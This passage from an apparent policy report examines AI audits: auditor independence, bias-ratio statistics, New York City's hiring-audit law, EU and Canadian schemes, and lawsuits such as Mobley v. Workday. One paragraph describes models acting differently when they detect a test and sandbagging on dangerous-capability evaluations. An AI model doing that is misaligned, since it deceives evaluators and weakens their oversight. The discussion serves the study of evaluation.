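More independent auditors tend to have less access. A journalist with no contract has no obligation to the vendor, but she usually has little data and may have no access to the system at all. The vendor's employees can see everything but have reason to judge it favorably. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommends both self-assessment, which draws on a company's inside knowledge, and independent evaluation, which can build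 on that work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, likewise sees outside assessment as a way to confirm a developer's claims "in appropriate contexts", a phrase that leaves open who decides which contexts are appropriate.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on all frontier developers to place outside evaluators inside their companies. Under its terms, a developer may not own the evaluator, give it other significant business or make its pay depend on what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its methods, its access and the terms of the deal. Developers should also host evaluators from several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

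These conditions would stop a developer from paying for a particular answer, but not from choosing a friendlier evaluator next year. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises this weakness in proposals for government-licensed private verifiers that compete for developers' business. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* calls for a separate body to handle accreditation and funding, because safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests that companies produce or on assessors they select. "Entirely" slightly overstates this, because the UK institute is part of a government, but it too had only as much time with Claude as Anthropic gave it. Brundage and colleagues would require somebody other than the developer to pay from level 3 upwards.

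When the auditor is an AI system, its independence also depends on what kind of model it runs on. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an auditing agent on who controls it, whether it runs on the same kind of model as the system it checks, and whether anything other than its own account confirms what it did. A model that audits invoices drafted by another model from its own family gets the lowest grade on the second criterion, presumably because the two may miss the same errors. Under this scheme, an AI system may gather evidence, but a named person with the authority to withhold the audit opinion must issue it.

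### What the technical standards provide

Official standards could supply the criteria that AI auditors lack. Under the EU AI Act, a system that follows a *harmonised standard*, one the European Commission has accepted for this purpose, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists the status of each standard as of 10 July 2026. National members had approved the quality management standard, which was due to be published that summer. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public comment. The drafts on bias and data quality, which matter most for the CV tool, were with the Commission, and public comment on them wasn't due to begin until September. A published standard has no special legal effect until the Commission accepts it.

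ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers a company's policies, division of responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews for its AI work. A company can get a certificate for meeting it. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It was still a draft when BSA (2024), a software industry group, wrote about it in October of that year, and ISO published it in 2025. The certificate covers procedure, so an employer could learn from it that the CV vendor has a system for dealing with bias, but not whether the tool's ratio is 0.8 or 0.6.

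NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and comes without a certificate. It divides risk management into four functions, *govern*, *map*, *measure* and *manage*. Many respondents to the NTIA's request for comment wanted companies to use the framework to assess themselves. It helps a company decide what to measure, but the company still has to decide what result is good enough.

### When one CV decides the result

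The four-fifths guideline sets a clear standard for what is good enough, but a precise threshold can produce arbitrary results. Suppose a smaller employer uses the CV tool, which recommends 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 12 of 50 from another. The rates are again 30% and 24%, so the ratio is 0.80 and the tool just meets the guideline. If it had recommended one fewer person from the second group, that group's rate would be 22%, the ratio would be 0.73, and the tool would fail.

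A significance test shows how little either result means. Across all 250 applicants, the tool recommended 28.8%. The usual test divides the gap between the groups by the variation to expect from chance:

*z* = (0.30 − 0.24) / √(0.288 × 0.712 × (1/200 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.84

Statisticians normally want a *z* of about 1.96 before they call a gap significant at the 95% level. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least as large as the one in the passing result would occur by chance about 40% of the time. The failing result, with a *z* of 1.12, is only slightly stronger evidence of bias, since a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The same percentages were much stronger evidence when each group had 1,000 applicants.

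This employer's data are consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.47 to 1.37. Even an unbiased tool that recommended 30% of each group would produce a ratio below 0.8 for the second group about one time in five. The employer would need about 1,370 applicants, in the same proportions, for the same percentages to be statistically significant. The vendor could reach that number by pooling records from many employers, but this might hide one employer's bad results.

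In a very large sample, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If the tool recommended 30% of 50,000 people in one group and 29% of 50,000 in another, the gap would be highly significant, with a *z* of about 3.5, but the ratio of the two rates would be 0.97. An auditor should therefore report both the size of a gap and how sure she is of it, because a pass or fail result conveys neither.

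### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Failures that are rare but serious need a different calculation. Suppose a surgical robot completes 3,000 simulated operations without a dangerous error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>. The highest rate that the auditor can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

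The auditor can say that the rate of dangerous errors is below about 1 in 1,000, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 10,000 dangerous errors in 10 million operations.

As a rule of thumb, *n* clean tests rule out error rates above 3/*n*. To lower that limit to 1 in a million, an auditor would need about 3 million clean tests. Tutt's self-driving car had to cover 265 million miles without a fatal accident for the same reason. If one test in 3,000 fails, the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, and the auditor would need about 4,750 tests in all, with no further errors, to bring it back down.

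If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 attempts on average, a malicious user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. A failure rate that sounds low for ordinary users can therefore offer almost no protection against a determined one.

### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

All these figures rest on the assumption that the tests resemble real use. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that they often don't. Organisations often judge AI systems by fixed sets of test questions, internal demonstrations and short trials, which reveal little about how the systems perform in practice or whom they affect. Ho and colleagues want continuing evaluation with a basis in law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests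 that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, and hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system.

If 2% of the robot's patients have an anatomy that the simulator never included, the 3,000 clean tests provide no evidence about 200,000 of the 10 million operations, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. An auditor would learn more from 100 simulations of that anatomy, or from the first few months of supervised use.

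Advanced models can behave differently when they detect a test, a difficulty that robots and CV tools mostly don't have. A model may follow the rules more carefully, or do worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in all of those. Of 3,000 clean results, only 300 are then evidence about ordinary use, and the auditor usually can't know which. The upper limit she can put on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100.

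Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors look for sandbagging from level 2, with some access to the model's internals, and check that the model they test is the one that customers get. Tests that look more like everyday work should also help. Monitoring after release would catch some of the remaining cases, but only once people are using the model. The risk of sandbagging is probably the best technical argument against relying on a single check before release, and it applies most to the models that governments most want to check.

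### An auditor's threshold and a court's

A civil court decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, on all the evidence. An auditor's 95% threshold limits false alarms. If the tool treats both groups alike, the test will wrongly flag it only 5% of the time. The threshold doesn't give the probability that the tool is biased, so it isn't directly comparable to the court's standard, even though 95% looks far higher.

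The small employer's figures show how much the two standards can differ. Suppose a judge initially thinks it equally likely that the tool treats the groups alike and that the true gap is six points. The figures of 60 in 200 and 12 in 50 are about 1.4 times as likely if the gap is real, so she should put the probability of a real gap at about 59%. An auditor would also be right to call the same evidence statistically indistinguishable from chance. However, US courts that hear discrimination cases often look for a gap of two or three standard deviations, a range the Supreme Court mentioned in 1977. An applicant with these figures would need other evidence, and she would still have to prove that the gap had harmed her.

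The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A court that acts on anything above 50% treats wrong verdicts for the claimant and for the defendant as equally bad. A regulator may see releasing a dangerous robot as 19 times as bad as keeping a safe one off the market, in which case it should want to be at least 95% sure that the robot is safe. The regulator can't use statistics to determine whether 19 is the right number. An auditor needs about 3,000 clean operations to be 95% confident that the robot's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only about 700 to be 50% confident.

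### Conditions for useful outside assessment

In September 2026, Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva set out eight conditions for effective outside assessment in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. They worry that a badly designed scheme could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

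An honest auditor of the CV tool might calculate the ratio correctly but never ask whether recruiters read the CVs that the tool ranks low. She might compare groups by race and sex, as the law requires, and miss what happens to people who have been ill. The vendor could then show her report to every employer that asked about bias. Bogen and her colleagues give New York City's law on audits of hiring tools as a real example of a scheme with too narrow a scope. The law appears to have done little to change how employers behave.

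## Whether mandatory audits and assessments have changed anything

New York City was the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its law has applied since July 2023, long enough for researchers to look for the audits, read them and interview the people who carried them out.

### What New York requires and what it leaves to employers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars an employer from screening applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation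 and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a new violation.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a very low ratio can keep using it once it has published the figure. The city's rule for applying the law includes a hypothetical audit in which only one ratio is below 0.8. That ratio is for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an auditor could have omitted this ratio.

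Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, carries more weight than any other criterion, or overrules other conclusions, including those of human staff. An employer that gave the CV tool's ranking 60% of the weight and a recruiter's score 40% would need an audit. If it changed the weights to 50% each, it wouldn't, and applicants couldn't tell. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) traces this test partly to lobbying. Software vendors asked the city for narrow definitions. Civil society groups wanted the city to drop the test because they expected employers to declare themselves exempt, but the city kept it.

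### How many employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students in autumn 2023 to search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

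The other 95% may not have broken the law. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one it considers exempt, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law changed that employer's behaviour, but nobody knows whether its recruiters treat applicants better than the software would have.

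The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after somebody applies. But a longer search didn't find many more audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched the websites of employers, vendors and auditors for about 18 months and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

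Employers have a good reason not to publish their audits. A ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant win a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year. They also report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. Fear of liability seems to weaken New York's rule, because an employer that obeys it may be giving evidence to people who could sue. This differs from Shavell's model, in which a safety rule and liability work well together.

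### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues analysed every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues studied a different sample of 13 reports and found that only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. Both results can be true because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The 13 reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of all reports would contain at least one that was. This calculation is only an illustration, since real ratios aren't independent and the two teams used different samples.

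Neither figure says much about discrimination, because so much of the data is missing. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If *s* people from a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and *x* more applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

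*s* / (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose that 200 more people, of unknown background, applied through the CV tool. If they all belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them all, the group's rate would fall from 24% to 20% and its ratio from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool recommended them all, the ratio would rise to 1.22. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the audits could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead resembled the known ones in race and sex, 28% would be.

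Some of the audits had little connection to real hiring. The rules allow test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In one case the auditor used randomly generated applicant scores, which can't show how the tool treats people. Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same software, and readers often couldn't tell how many, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, though the law requires a new audit every year while the tool is in use.

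Companies still advertised their audit results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most auditors liked the purpose of the law, but they agreed that it worked badly. They commonly had trouble getting data, because the law places duties on employers while vendors often hold the records. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Another had a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were men because half the population is. An auditor pointed out that the city's guidance on choosing data was so limited that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that gave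 excellent results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also leave unclear whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

The interviews also contain the best evidence that the law did some good. One auditor said that clients had started to think about responsible use of AI and that the audit had given them a single document describing their system. Another said that staff outside the technical team could then see they were entitled to a say in how the company used AI. Some clients who had been reluctant to share data gave full access after the first results suggested a problem. These are the impressions of people who sell audits, but they describe a real benefit that a search of company websites would miss.

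### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Officials had found one problem when they checked the postings of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

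A complaint-based system was always likely to work poorly in hiring, because few applicants know that software ranked them or whether the employer needed an audit.

The law is still in force, and enforcement may soon improve. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and said it would interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, reported in November that he had a larger budget and more staff, and that algorithmic decision-making was one of his early priorities. It advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, his plan for AI emphasises enforcing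 existing laws.

Amendments that took effect in Illinois in January 2026 require employers to give notice that they use AI and prohibit them from using it in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). New York's audit law, by contrast, requires employers to publish a ratio and leaves discrimination to other laws.

### Audits of large online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act is harder for online platforms to avoid than New York's law is for employers. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Under Article 37, each of them must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have recently sold the platform other services related to the audit.

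The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each of the platform's duties, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The designated companies published their first reports in late 2024, and large accounting firms did much of the auditing. Hartmann and colleagues had relayed a warning that platforms could use their market power to capture their auditors. Several platforms received negative opinions, which shows that auditors will sometimes criticise a paying client. But one minor lapse is enough for a negative opinion, so the opinion alone doesn't show how bad a platform's failings were.

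It is hard to find a penalty that began with an audit. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertisement archive and barriers to researchers who wanted data. It had opened that case in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports were published.

The Act's separate duty to assess risks has had a clearer success. In 2024 TikTok released an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case in April because TikTok hadn't assessed the risks, including addiction, before launching the rewards. By August the company had made a binding promise to withdraw the scheme throughout the EU. The threat of an order to suspend the scheme probably persuaded TikTok, but the missing assessment gave the Commission a simple violation to act on, without having to prove that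 the app had made anyone addicted.

### Canada's published assessments

Canada's federal departments have had to complete their scored questionnaire for new automated decision systems since April 2020. They must also publish the results, but few have appeared. In spring 2024, Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, had a list of about 300 automated tools that Canadian public bodies had used, almost all of them federal. The government's website then had fewer than 20 assessments.

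Part of the gap is legitimate, because the rule doesn't cover systems that were already running in 2020 or tools that play no part in decisions about people. But the departments judge for themselves whether a tool plays such a part, so, as in New York, an outsider can't tell whether a missing assessment means that the tool is exempt or that the department ignored the rule.

The Treasury Board, which oversees the scheme, has reviewed and tightened it several times. In 2023 it extended the rule to systems that departments use on their own staff, and required departments to publish expert reviews, or summaries of them, before launch. These changes addressed weaknesses in the scheme, but they don't show whether the questionnaire improves decisions. The published forms contain only officials' final answers, so readers can't tell what officials would have built without the questionnaire.

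### What older kinds of assessment achieved

Environmental assessments have a much longer record, because the US National Environmental Policy Act took effect in 1970. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act forbids only "uninformed" decisions, so an agency may go ahead with a project even if it predicts serious damage. In the 1980s Paul Culhane and colleagues compared 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements with what later happened. Few were plainly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly close to the outcome, and many were too vague to test properly.

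Other researchers found effects that don't depend on accurate forecasts. In his book *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor argued that the Act changed agencies from within. They had to hire environmental specialists to write the statements, and these specialists could win arguments with colleagues by pointing out that opponents might sue. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen later described how agencies often promise to reduce a project's damage so that they can avoid writing a full statement. The environment may then benefit even though no full statement is written. Critics of Local Law 144 who count missing audits may overlook similar changes in behavior, as with the employer that stopped using automated tools in New York.

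Data protection law provides a closer comparison. The GDPR requires companies and public bodies to write an impact assessment before they use personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. South Wales Police wrote one and still went ahead with using live facial recognition in public. But in 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that the police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the assessment hadn't dealt properly with people's right to privacy. The man who brought the case won without having to show that the system had misidentified him.

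A regulator can use an assessment in a similar way. In October 2023 the UK's Information Commissioner told Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, that it might not have properly assessed the privacy risks of its AI chatbot before launch. Snap redid the assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024, satisfied with the company's precautions. In both cases the assessment mattered because somebody with legal power read it and found it inadequate, but the system was already in use by then.

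### Two explanations for the weak results

Critics of mandatory audits can argue that New York's results were predictable and that stricter rules would mostly produce longer documents. On this view, a company that must produce a document will produce the cheapest one that satisfies the rule, or find a reason the rule doesn't apply. Vendors then use the document as advertising, and applicants are no better off.

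Defenders of mandatory audits reply that New York made little effort to make them work. The city let employers exempt themselves, set no standard for the results to meet, and checked compliance so poorly that it missed most of the problems in the few audits it read. Groves and colleagues criticize the law harshly but still want better audit laws, with clearer definitions and duties for developers. Gerchick and colleagues want companies to submit audits to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place, and want auditors to test for bias against more groups.

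The defenders explain the New York results better, because the gaps in the law are enough to account for most of them. That doesn't show that a stronger law would work. The critics' best point is that the gaps came from vendors lobbying for narrow definitions, and vendors would presumably lobby against a stricter law too.

New York may soon provide a partial test. If Levine's department starts to fine employers, the number of published audits should rise under either explanation. The defenders will have a strong case if vendors then correct the tools with low ratios or employers drop them, and the critics will have one if hiring stays the same despite the additional audits. Better ratios alone wouldn't settle the dispute, because an auditor can improve a ratio by choosing different data. Researchers would need to know whom employers interviewed and hired, and to compare those results with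 hiring by similar employers outside the city.

An experiment on pollution audits shows what better evidence would look like. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when emissions were actually above it. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a system in which they couldn't choose their auditors. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that somebody might repeat their measurements. Their reports became much more accurate, and the factories polluted less. The experiment can't show which of these changes mattered most, but it shows that mandatory audits can reduce harm when the company under audit doesn't control the auditor.

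Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI audits, and no study has yet measured how much harm any of these AI rules has prevented. Emissions are also easier to measure than unfair rejections. To repeat the experiment with hiring software, researchers would need an independent measure of who deserved an interview, along with the race and sex of every applicant. Most of New York's audits lacked that demographic information for at least some applicants.

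## Whether people harmed by AI can prove it and be compensated

Thierer and others who prefer to wait for proven harm assume that people such as rejected job applicants can bring a case and win it. An applicant must first learn that software was involved and find the company responsible. Then she needs evidence from that company and a loss that the law recognises. She also has to prove that the software made the difference, which means showing what would have happened to her application if the tool had been fair. Researchers haven't answered that question for hiring software in general. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have faced all of these obstacles. Families who have sued chatbot companies over suicides have an easier start, because they usually know which product was involved.

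### Learning that software was involved

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He suspected an algorithm, partly because of when the rejections arrived. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes one application that he says he sent at 12:55 a.m. and that the employer rejected at 1:50 a.m. Recruiters are unlikely to be reading CVs at that hour. If the software had held its rejections until office hours, he would not have had this clue.

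The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often don't know when somebody is using AI in a way that affects them. A job applicant who doesn't know can lose her claim by missing the deadline. Under US federal law, she must normally complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) within 180 days, or 300 days in states with their own agency, before she can sue for race or sex discrimination.

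Even people who have joined a lawsuit may not know whether the software assessed them. More than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim against Workday. The claim is open only to applicants whom Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company told the court in November that for the overwhelming majority there is no evidence that this happened. The applicants never had the records that would show whether this is true. Because of Colorado's notice duty, later applicants in that state will not have this particular problem.

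### Finding the company responsible

An employer and its software vendor can each blame the other for a hiring decision. When the job applicant Derek Mobley sued Workday, the company argued that its customers made the decisions and that, as a software vendor, it was not covered by employment discrimination law. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in July 2024. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it a traditional employer's task, rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

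The judge in Mobley v. Workday contrasted Workday's tools, which Mobley alleged took part in hiring decisions, with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. She also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know what it does. The lawyers accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would then be liable for it unless the vendor counted as an agent.

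The ruling let applicants sue an AI vendor directly, but Lin had to assume that Mobley's account was true. She dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers, and his claim that it discriminated on purpose, because he had alleged no facts that suggested intent. Workday now says that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, and that a court could therefore judge only job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

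Other AI products involve more companies. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from a US company such as Meta. If the chatbot gives a patient false advice, she can sue the local firm in her own courts, but the law is unsettled on whether the US company also owes her anything. If the local firm has no money, she may be compensated only if the US company is liable.

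### Getting the evidence

The person who must prove the case starts without the applicants' records, which the employer has, or the model, which the vendor has. The court in *Mobley* had already refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The claim 15,000 people joined is based on age, but according to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that the data the plaintiffs did obtain contain no ages and that their expert therefore didn't analyse age.

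European law gives applicants only a little more help. Galina Meister, a software specialist born in Russia, applied twice for the same job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else or why. But it said a national court could count a company's refusal to give any information as part of the evidence of discrimination, which helps applicants who already have some other evidence.

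People harmed by chatbots often, but not always, have a record of the conversation. The complaint in *Emma Doe v. Google*, a case about a 13-year-old girl, relies on her school's logs of what she did on a laptop. Bot Mutiny reports that these logs include replies from Google's chatbot, Gemini, only where the girl pasted or repeated them.

A company can gain from this shortage of evidence. In the model by Burnat and Davidson, a vendor that controls the evidence can halve its expected penalty either by making its product half as dangerous or by making usable evidence half as likely to emerge. The second may be much cheaper. Courts reduce this advantage when they order disclosure and draw conclusions against companies that kept no records.

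### Why no single applicant can prove causation

Suppose that 10,000 people from the second group apply through the CV tool. A fair tool would reject 70% of them, and bias raises this to 76%. The tool therefore rejects 7,600 people instead of 7,000, and 600 people have lost an interview because of bias. Nothing in the totals shows which 600. If *r*<sub>0</sub> is the rejection rate without bias and *r* the rate with it, the chance that bias made the difference for any one rejected applicant is

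(*r* − *r*<sub>0</sub>) / *r* = (0.76 − 0.70) / 0.76 ≈ 8%

This is far below the civil standard of more than 50%, so each of the 7,600 would lose if she sued alone with only this evidence. The vendor would then pay nothing for 600 real injuries.

The formula gives more than 50% only if bias more than doubles the rejection rate. That can't happen when a fair tool would already reject 70% of people, because the rate would have to exceed 140%. Statistics alone therefore can't prove an individual claim when a fair tool would reject most people, however biased the actual tool is. Statistics can be enough for rare injuries. If a defect in a surgical robot raises the rate of a serious complication from 1% to 3%, each patient who suffers it can show a 67% chance that the defect caused it.

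The 8% figure also assumes that the tool wrongly rejected some people in the group but didn't wrongly recommend any. If it wrongly rejected 1,600 and wrongly recommended 1,000 others, the totals would be the same, but the chance that any given rejected applicant had been wrongly rejected would be 21%, which is still below 50%.

Evidence about the individual can resolve this. If the vendor kept the version of the model that ranked her, an expert could correct the fault, run her CV through it again and see whether it now recommended her. Her 8% would then move close to 0% or 100%. Proving causation for hiring software is therefore largely a problem of access and record-keeping, and a rule that made vendors keep old versions and inputs would help her more than a lower standard of proof.

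Mobley had no access to the model when he sued, so he relied on the number of times he had been rejected. Judge Lin accepted at that early stage that more than 100 rejections, some within hours, made it plausible that the software had rejected him for something other than his qualifications. The inference is reasonable, but it wouldn't be enough at trial. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports the plaintiffs' figures, taken from a Workday witness, of more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, someone who applied 100 times would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. But if every applicant had applied 100 times, about 1,300 of them would have had no offers through luck alone. Real applicants differ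 in their skills and in the jobs they apply for, so the true number is probably higher.

Courts could also award damages in proportion to the probability that bias lost an applicant an interview. If an interview leads to a job one time in ten, and the job is worth €10,000 more to the applicant than her next best option, each lost interview is worth €1,000 and the 600 together are worth €600,000. The vendor would bear the full cost of its bias if it paid each of the 7,600 rejected applicants €79. But 7,000 of them would be paid for a loss they never suffered, the other 600 would get far less than the €1,000 they lost, and nobody would sue alone for €79.

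Some courts award compensation for lost chances. In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), an English court upheld an award of £100 to a woman whom a theatre manager had wrongly kept out of the last round of a beauty contest, in which 50 finalists were competing for 12 prizes. The applicant can't show that bias kept her out of anything, whereas in *Chaplin* everyone agreed that the manager had kept the woman out, and only the result of the contest was uncertain.

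### Suing as a group

Disparate-impact law removes part of the problem because plaintiffs start by proving a fact about the group. The 10,000 applicants can show together that the tool's rejection rate is too high, without saying which of them it would have recommended. Courts decide later who gets the money, and US courts have sometimes divided it among the plaintiffs. In *Dougherty v. Barry* (1989), eight firefighters in Washington, DC, had lost out on the same two promotions. A federal appeals court held that the trial judge should have divided the value of two promotions among them instead of paying all eight as if each would have been promoted.

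The Supreme Court made it harder to sue as a group in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). It refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotion, mainly because thousands of local managers had made the decisions and no common policy connected them. It also rejected a plan to try a sample of cases and apply the average result to everyone else. A single algorithm is more likely to count as a common policy than the separate decisions of thousands of managers, as long as every employer uses it in the same way.

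The dispute in *Mobley* is now mostly about that condition. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go ahead as a *collective action*, which people must opt in to join. The eligible group is applicants aged 40 or over who had been denied a recommendation by Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 (Holland & Knight, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the test for this first step a "low bar". Lin found a common policy in the use of Workday's recommendation system, and two months later she added applicants assessed by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. She left the differences between the products for the second step, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. At that step the court looks much more closely, normally after the employer has asked it to break up the group (Davis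 Wright Tremaine, 2025).

The plaintiffs have also widened the case. On 22 June 2026 Lin let them sue under California law on behalf of people who lived and applied elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters in the state. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that Lin also allowed a claim that the software counts signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, against applicants. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The disability claim would help the applicant who took a year off with cancer, but so far the court has decided only that the plaintiffs may try to prove it.

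In September the plaintiffs asked for a full *class action* over race, sex, age and disability. Members of such a class needn't opt in, which could greatly increase the number of people paid. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected during the period. Even if every rejected person had applied 100 times, that would be 11 million people. Only about 15,000 have opted in to the age claim, though many of the 11 million would be too young for it.

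Workday filed its reply on 10 November 2026, along with a request to break up the age collective. Workday says that the classes would cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, and that two companies built the three features being challenged, which each customer switches on and sets up for itself. Bot Mutiny also reports Workday's comparison of the plaintiffs' own statements, which described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of these features and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

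The point about different settings is serious after *Wal-Mart*, but the comparison of applicants' statements is much weaker. People joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so their statements would describe rejection whether or not the software was biased. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants got through at the two sets of employers, but the plaintiffs don't have the age data this requires.

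Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, just over four years after Mobley sued. If she refuses to certify the class and breaks up the collective, each member will have to sue alone and face the 8%. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### Losses that courts don't count

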